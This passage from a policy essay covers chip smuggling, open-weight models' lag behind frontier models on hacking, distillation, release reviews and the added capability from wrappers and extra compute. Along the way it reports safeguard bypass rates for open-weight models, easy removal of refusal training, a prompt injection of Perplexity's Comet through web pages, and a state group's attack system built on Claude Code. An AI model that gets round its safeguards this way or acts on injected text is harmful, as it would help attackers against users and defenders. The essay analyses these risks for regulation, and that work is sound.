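In late 2023 the restrictions expanded to cover any company headquartered in China, wherever it received the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that this still applied.

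The best-known case of evasion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that a newly created Singaporean company took over Megaspeed about three weeks after the stricter rule came out. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. After the Chinese company Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, Megaspeed received billions of dollars in financing and spent the money on chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

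Nvidia says it stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked for the sales records a month earlier, but Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave Congress a closed interview on 1 December 2026. A senior House Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" an earlier position that there was little or no smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

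Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity reached China by all routes. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips. There is no official count to compare with this one firm's estimate, but a register that followed each chip from the factory to its final owner would have supplied one.

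Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, blamed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No single control would stop all three. A location check could reveal that a chip had been smuggled into China, but it would not flag a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer was renting over the internet, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. Catching the rental requires checking the customer, and a shell company can pass that check unless somebody investigates who is behind it.

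A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to get a licence before providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, presented the rule as a way to stop companies avoiding the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers concerned. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, which suggests that they expect the government to enforce it and that the cost will be high.

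Export controls have value despite the leaks, since Chinese companies might have bought far more chips if they could have done so openly. But a great many chips got through even though conditions favoured an infrastructure rule, with one dominant supplier, a strong government and very expensive goods. Export controls can still slow a rival's largest training runs when some chips get through, but the hospital attacker needs only a few chips, which almost anyone can legally buy or rent.

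### What the checks would reveal about users

Checks on running models also threaten privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and business plans, and a company cannot screen those messages for misuse without examining them. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that such screening intrudes on users more directly than watching training runs does, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. In May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept its logs for up to 90. OpenAI also let approved customers keep their content out of the logs, but a compulsory monitoring rule might have to end that option.

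Supporters of infrastructure rules reply that a company can often limit itself to metadata, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. This works well for training, since a large training run stands out by its size, but much less well for misuse, because writing a fraudulent email takes no more computing than writing an honest one.

Supporters of infrastructure rules also hope to use secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. A developer could train a model inside one and prove to the regulator that it had stayed below a threshold or carried out a safety test, without revealing the weights. As of April 2026, the enclaves on AI chips could not yet work across several chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break into the enclaves on ordinary processors.

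Enclaves would protect the privacy of lawful customers, but they would hide other users from regulators just as well, as they already hide the agents in Spore.fun.

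## How quickly frontier capabilities reach open-weight models

Licensing frontier developers controls a dangerous capability only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that also has it. In 2026, by most estimates, open-weight models took about four to seven months to match frontier capabilities.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

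For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag. Because the scores have margins of error, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and the average lag becomes six months if the open-weight model's score has to be higher outright.

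Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two might count as level under the generous standard.

Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this index the lag had grown slightly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open-weight models were catching up faster. It measured how long they took to match the first closed model of each new type. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysis treats as the start of the agent era. Both findings can be true, because the leading companies keep improving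 their models while others are matching the first one. But the analysis compares only three eras, and the 4.8 months rises to six if the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead.

A general index may be a poor guide to hacking ability, the danger that worried governments most in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because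 it has few such simulations and because a model that can hack may still stall if it cannot follow a long plan.

Estimates from later in the year are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a hacking version of Epoch's index and placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that a Moonshot model released in October performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's release and five months to the release of its weights.

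Even if the lag stays steady, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Z.ai had given a similar warning about the model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

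### Why the practical gap may be wider

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Developers of closed models also sometimes withhold their best models, which leaves those models out of the index.

Developers can now raise a model's score on a public test without training on its questions. They can build thousands of practice exercises that closely resemble the test, and the model then improves more at that kind of exercise than at the work the test is supposed to represent. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Kimi K3 might outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but that SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attributed this partly to the weakness of benchmarks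 and partly to Anthropic's better wrappers.

Small differences also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose one model completes each step of a 32-step attack 99% of the time and another does so 95% of the time. They would look similar on a test of single steps. But if any failure ends the attack, the first model succeeds in 72% of its attempts and the second in only 19%.

The time between training a model and releasing it adds to a company's private lead. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who also estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. With a delay like Anthropic's, a four-month lag between public releases could mean that the leading company was nearly eight months ahead internally. Only a rule that covers internal models would apply during the first half of that time.

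### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The newsletter Interconnects called it clearly the strongest open model ever released. K3 came third on one widely used index, behind only Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a ranking of web-design code. Interconnects concluded that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had fallen to between three and five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the lag was at least four months and probably six, partly because Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort.

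K3 was much weaker at hacking. A week after its release, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A government that judged K3 by its general ranking would have overestimated the danger from K3's hacking ability, but it would also have been wrong to relax, because Z.ai announced the much more capable GLM-5.3 three weeks later.

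K3 is too large for a home computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and just storing them would take the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. The model uses only about 50 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation but not the storage. Its successor has around 3 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

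That is still only three ordinary servers with eight chips each, so the attacker in the hospital case could rent enough equipment. Cloud companies would have a chance to notice, unlike with a model that runs on a desktop. Other open-weight models cost less to run than their closed equivalents. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models used for comparison.

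Moonshot did not submit K3 for the US government's voluntary review before releasing it. thezvi guessed at a 10% chance that people would regret the release of the weights and a 2% chance that it would be a serious mistake. These guesses fit a common view of K3, that the likely harm was modest but the worst case was still worth worrying about.

### How much distillation matters

A developer that distils a closed model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are valuable because they show how to solve hard problems step by step, and the developer would otherwise have to pay experts or use a lot of computing power to produce them. But the developer still needs a capable model to train, because distillation mostly improves post-training and does much less to replace the expensive pre-training stage.

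If Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable, as the White House alleged, it had little time to do so. By Cloutier and colleagues' dates, Anthropic released Fable in early June, export controls ended public access to it on 12 June, and K3 came out on 16 July. Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but they can hardly explain the whole model. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models over a longer period.

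Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little. Moonshot had changed the model's design and training methods, and reported that K3 got about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as the previous generation. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed, but explains nowhere near all of K3's performance. thezvi also judges K3's post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pre-training, which is what one would expect if training on Claude's answers had helped.

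The two accounts differ less than the political argument about K3 suggests. Outsiders cannot easily settle the remaining disagreement because they do not know what data Moonshot used. Many of the people arguing about it also have something to gain, since American developers look better if their rivals depend on copying, and supporters of open models look better if those rivals do not.

K3 may have scored poorly on hacking because it was trained on Fable's answers. Fable refuses many requests for help with hacking, so those answers would contain few examples of it. thezvi quotes a user who suggested this, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises distillation as a possible explanation. If this is correct, a closed model's refusals protect the public both by denying help to attackers and by limiting what models trained on its answers learn about hacking.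 But Moonshot may have left hacking out of the training data, or K3 may be weaker at difficult reasoning than its benchmarks imply.

### What a month of review costs

Distillation affects how much a government gains or loses by delaying a release. Suppose a closed model is ready today and open-weight developers are four months behind. Suppose also that the government reviews the model for a month, about as long as the American executive order of June 2026 allows, and gives a group of trusted defenders access from the first day.

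| | No review | One-month review, open developers work independently | One-month review, open developers must distil the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model reaches the public | Today | After 1 month | After 1 month |
| Open-weight model catches up | After 4 months | After 4 months | After 5 months |
| Closed model's public lead | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Time for trusted defenders to prepare | 4 months | 4 months | 5 months |

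If open developers work independently, a one-month review shortens the closed model's public lead by 25% and gives defenders no extra time, though it still keeps attackers from using the closed model during that month. If open developers can't start copying until the closed model is released, the review delays both models by a month and the closed developer keeps its full lead.

Most developers probably do some of both. Suppose an open developer needs three months of its own work followed by one month of distillation. A one-month review would not slow it down, because it would still be doing its own work when the closed model came out. Only a review longer than three months would delay the open-weight model. Unless distillation matters much more than either Interconnects or thezvi believes, a short review mainly uses up the leading company's advantage.

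The review may cause little delay in practice. A company that already spends months testing a finished model could let the government test it at the same time, without delaying the release. The delay is much longer for a company that would otherwise release at once, but its model is also the one that most needs the review.

### Safeguards after the weights are public

The delay before frontier capabilities reach open-weight models matters more because those models' safeguards have not lasted so far. AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

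Some recent open-weight models hardly needed modifying before they would help with dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it received. Z.ai spent longer on GLM-5.3's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Claude is made by the researchers' own employer. These tests left the models' weights unchanged. Someone who can also retrain a model has more ways to get past its safeguards, so they are unlikely to hold up better.

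Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike a refusal, this approach leaves no hidden ability for an attacker to unlock. Yet AISI found K3.1 Pro to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's June model. It might have been better still with the missing data, but the cut did not keep it below a level that governments worry about. Finding flaws in software draws on much the same skills as writing software, and no developer wants to remove those.

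### Whether money will keep buying a lead

The lag in 2026 depended on a few companies spending far more than everyone else. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the resulting advantage will eventually shrink even if the leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute (C, in operations) rises, but by less and less:

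Loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can remove. Now take two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Both developers benefit, so the meek one's effective compute grows about 3.9 times a year. The rich one also spends about 3.6 times more every year, so its effective compute grows 14 times a year. After t years, the difference between them is:

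Difference in loss = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155]

With these numbers, the rich developer's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years, then declines. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the rich developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The advantage shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor, and the rich developer has less left to gain.

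The argument assumes that the formula will keep working at much larger scales, that the meek developer gets every improvement in chips and methods as soon as the rich one does, and that both train their models on the same fixed body of text. An older version of the formula puts the peak at about ten years instead of three, so the timing is very uncertain even if the shape of the curve is right.

The most doubtful assumption is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in contests, where a slight advantage can decide who wins, and hacking is a contest between attacker and defender. They are also unsure whether the argument applies when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, which can teach them things not found in human text. In their own evidence, cheap commercial models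 had moved closer to the best ones on a test of general knowledge, but the gap seemed steady or growing when they compared models by size.

The steady lag of 2026 doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot and Z.ai are large companies with budgets far above $1,000. If the argument is right, perimeter regulation will eventually face too many capable developers to license. Gundlach and colleagues call the present a "governance window", in which governments can still regulate a few organisations and learn from them how to handle models that everyone will later have. They also warn that those few organisations can accumulate power during this window.

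### Using the interval

Defenders first need to use the closed model to find flaws before an open-weight model can, as the members of Project Glasswing did. But users are not protected from a flaw until they install the fix.

Publishing a fix can temporarily put users at greater risk. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies should therefore use some of the time before frontier capabilities reach open-weight models to shorten the delay between writing a fix and delivering it. Otherwise, attackers will be able to use the thousands of fixes as a list of targets.

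A hospital cannot search its suppliers' code, but it can turn on automatic updates, replace equipment that no longer receives them, and keep tested backups that an intruder on its network cannot reach. Few of these jobs are difficult, but replacing equipment can easily take more than seven months if the hospital has to budget for it a year ahead.

Interconnects warns that strict rules on open-weight models would make people think they no longer need to prepare, when the rules would only have delayed the danger slightly. It also argues that the risks have been exaggerated so far, and that even an open release of Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm. Few defenders could have relied on that judgement in advance, and closed models have improved a great deal since. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with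 their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete AISI's hardest test, but if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one will be able to by about the middle of 2027.

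## How much wrappers and agents add after a model has been approved

A government approves a model based on tests that used a particular wrapper and a limited amount of computing. After release, people put the model into other wrappers and let it run for longer. If these changes add little to what the model can do, approving it largely amounts to approving the products built on it, but if they add a lot, a model that passed every test could still become part of a dangerous system.

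### Three kinds of gain

In their paper on non-model gains, Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release works only if the developer can find out what other people will get the model to do. Developers try to, but a wrapper costs far less to build than a model does to train, so many more people can experiment with wrappers than any developer employs.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model runs, for example by having it reason for longer or combine many attempts. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers had it repeatedly combine its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An attacker who can pay for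 extra computing power may therefore be able to use an open-weight model instead of having to get past a closed model's safeguards.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, or from retraining it for a narrow job. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on frontier models add no such gain. They also think basic tools help less as models improve, while complicated systems may help more because better models can use them.

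Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as a government's private list of software flaws. Few people hold such assets, so this gain matters mainly for what governments can do. It is also the hardest gain to measure. Goemans and colleagues cite an early estimate from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) that specialised data can improve a model as much as increasing its pre-training 1,000-fold would. That estimate is three years old and concerns much weaker models, so it is a poor guide to what an asset would add today.

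Models may later gain other capabilities. A model that controls a robot can do physical damage, and one that keeps learning after release may come to differ from the version the regulator tested. Large numbers of agents may also act together in ways that regulators could not predict by testing a single model.

### What extra computing adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured inference gain directly. It kept the wrapper simple and gave models much more inference compute than testers normally allow. The table shows the average gain for six frontier models, each of which attempted every task ten times.

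| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
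| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

Feedback may explain part of the pattern. In half the attempts, the models learned whether each answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback by seeing whether an attack works.

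Models do get much better at hacking when given more computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a separate AISI study of simulated attacks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular skill.

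A regulator could afford to discover much of this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens. At that average cost, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

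But the regulator cannot find an upper limit this way. Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much to find as the last. A hostile government could spend more on one target than the regulator spent on the whole test. Computing also gets cheaper, so an attack that only a government can afford at the time of approval may be within a criminal's budget a few years later.

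### What a better wrapper adds

The largest recent effect of a wrapper was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra's results in two wrappers. The standard wrapper carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The other kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off. At the highest reasoning setting, the second wrapper raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332. At the low setting, it raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

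OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every turn.

A regulator that used only the standard wrapper would have badly underestimated both models. But OpenAI could have told the regulator about these settings, because it already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore a strong reason to make developers test a model with the features they sell, but weaker evidence that outsiders will discover abilities the developer missed.

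Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. The tests used three wrappers: a simple loop of thinking and acting, one that plans before it acts, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, the choice of wrapper changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained the most on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the wrapper.

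The effect is probably smaller than 28 points. That figure excludes runs that a software bug interrupted, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web-browsing tool, which may account for some of the difference. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the planner might have added less with it on. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points.

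### Whether better models make wrappers unnecessary

A strong model can make its own plans, keep its own notes and write its own tools. If models take over the work that wrappers used to do, the gains from a new wrapper should shrink, and a test of the model should become more informative.

Results on software repair fit this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o, an older model, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the wrapper. The range for Claude Opus was much narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it covers two versions of the model, 4 and 4.5.

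Most such comparisons run each combination of model and wrapper only once, so they cannot separate the wrapper's effect from luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, addressed this by repeating runs without changing anything. They tested seven models in three popular coding wrappers. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the wrapper altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged combination. Changing the model altered 26%. No wrapper was consistently the best, and where there was enough data to put an upper limit on the difference between wrappers, that limit was 2 to 5 points.

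The exceptions included OpenCode, a wrapper that trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it stopped whenever an answer exceeded the length limit. With another model, it led a rival wrapper by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A tester who tried only one combination of wrapper and model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either.

The choice of wrapper often affects cost more than it affects success. Liu and Han found that the most expensive wrapper cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens used but a difference of at most 8 points in success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three wrappers on 642 tasks. Task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model explained 2.7%,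 and the wrapper explained 0.3%. The model's share would presumably have been larger if the test had included weak models.

Other evidence for absorption is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared models across seven wrappers. On a lenient measure of success, stronger models' results varied less between wrappers (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted as success, the relationship almost disappeared (+0.16).

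*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that a wrapper designed for ARC-AGI-3 beat a general one even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the experiment. The specialised wrapper only organised the work, without adding rules or solutions. For example, it had a script restart a lost game instead of leaving that to the model. Adding this one feature to the general wrapper recovered about 34% to 60% of the difference. The better results also used more computing, so better organisation may not fully explain them.

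Models cannot yet reliably build their own wrappers. If they could, outsiders would have little left to add. Lehmann and Vahdati (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026) had frontier models write a complete wrapper for ARC-AGI-3 and revise it twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and the revisions did not reliably help on new games.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. The coding wrappers were all competent, widely used products, and choosing between them made little difference. The large effects appeared when a wrapper lacked something basic, such as memory, or when the task was long and unfamiliar. Breaking into a strange network is such a task, so a regulator should not assume that the results for software repair apply to it.

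None of these experiments included a wrapper built for crime. The Chinese state-sponsored group that built an attack system around Claude Code in 2025 did not submit it to a benchmark before using it. A regulator can cheaply test a model in the best public wrappers but will not have the private ones.

### Where else to put the rules

Goemans and colleagues first propose better testing of models. A tester cannot find everything a model might do, so they suggest asking what someone could get it to do with a given amount of time and resources. A regulator might specify, for example, a criminal gang with $10,000 and a month. Testers would repeat the tests after release as new wrappers appear, and try to forecast later gains. Forecasts should work better for extra computing, which has fairly regular effects, than for wrappers, which depend on someone having a good idea.

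Goemans and colleagues then propose four levels of governance beyond the model:

| Level | Who would have duties | What they might have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Firms whose products make a model much more capable | Test and protect the whole product, as a frontier developer does with a model | Finding the few that matter among thousands |
| Company | Organisations that supply frontier models or systems | Review risks before adding longer reasoning or a new kind of wrapper | Does not reach open-weight models or scattered developers |
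| Agent | Those who build and run agents | Limit what agents can access, give them identities, and test how they behave in groups | Tests of groups are still immature |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computers | Check customers and look for signs of misuse | Privacy, cost and the scale of monitoring |

Regulating at the system level is the newest of these ideas. The maker of a coding assistant or hacking tool that greatly outperforms the model inside it would take on frontier duties, while the maker of a language-learning app would not. This would require measuring how much each product adds to its model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that the measured gain depends heavily on which wrapper is used as the baseline.

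Goemans and colleagues want these levels, along with efforts to make society more resilient, to supplement model rules, not replace them. They expect the model to remain important but think regulating it may achieve less as gains from other sources grow. Most of them work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on part of the burden, though their proposal would leave the company's existing duties in place. They concede that several of the levels may prove impractical and argue that governments should find out before model rules fail.

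### The agents people use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agents on the market, covering 30 products as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to carry out general tasks with little supervision, be available to the public, and either be popular or come from an important company. Thirteen automate work inside businesses, twelve are chat products with tools, and five operate a web browser or other software on the user's device. American companies make 21 of the 30, and Chinese companies make five.

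Almost all of the 30 agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the frontier companies and Chinese developers use their own models. This supports perimeter regulation, because duties on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would affect the model inside nearly every popular agent. But the survey selected for popularity, so it would miss a small agent built on an open-weight model.

Much less is known about the safety of the finished products. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a published safety report that covered the agent as well as the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no public information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents. Some companies may have run tests without publishing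 them, and only four companies gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries.

Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a web browser with a built-in agent that carries out a user's task without asking for further approval. In 2025 security researchers showed that attackers could give the agent commands by putting malicious text on a web page. A test of the underlying model alone could easily miss this danger, because it arises when the agent reads untrusted pages while it has access to the user's accounts. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent.

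With business products, there may be no one who knows both the model and all its uses. HubSpot, a software company, lets its customers assemble agents from templates, using a model from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Companies that offer such tools often leave safeguards to the customer. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for a user to stop them.

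Seven of the surveyed products have open-source wrappers, and other such wrappers exist outside the survey. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. Hu and Rong note that anyone can turn such a program into a different agent within hours. There is little systematic evidence about how people use OpenClaw or how often it causes harm. When it runs on a downloaded model, possibly no company has a record of its use.

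### Who answers for a modified model

The European Commission's one-third test for modified models, which exempted the attacker in the hospital case, depends on how much compute went into the original model. Developers often keep that figure secret. If the modifier cannot know or estimate it, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at one-third of 10^25 operations.

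Suppose somebody takes an open-weight model with 50 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 operations, and retrains it on 1,000 examples of successful hacking. If each example is 10,000 tokens long, the job involves 10 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 50 billion × 10 million = 3 × 10^18 operations

The Commission's limit for this model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the job could be a million times larger and still stay under it. Yet a job as small as this one may be enough to remove a model's refusals. The test makes sense for identifying who has built what amounts to a new model, but it works poorly for identifying who has made an existing model more dangerous, because that can take so little computing.

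A wrapper that doesn't change the model's weights uses no training compute, so its author can never reach the limit, however much capability the wrapper adds. Ansari found that the other rules based on training compute also impose no duties on the use of compute to run a model. California's SB 53 would not cover the wrapper's author either, because it applies only to developers that train models above its threshold.

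The developer of a wrapper or agent may still have other duties. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a finished AI product is the provider of a system, and its duties depend on the product's use. A firm that turns a general chatbot into software for ranking job applicants would become responsible for a high-risk system once the postponed rules start. A hacking agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these rules would not require anyone to test it for hacking risks.

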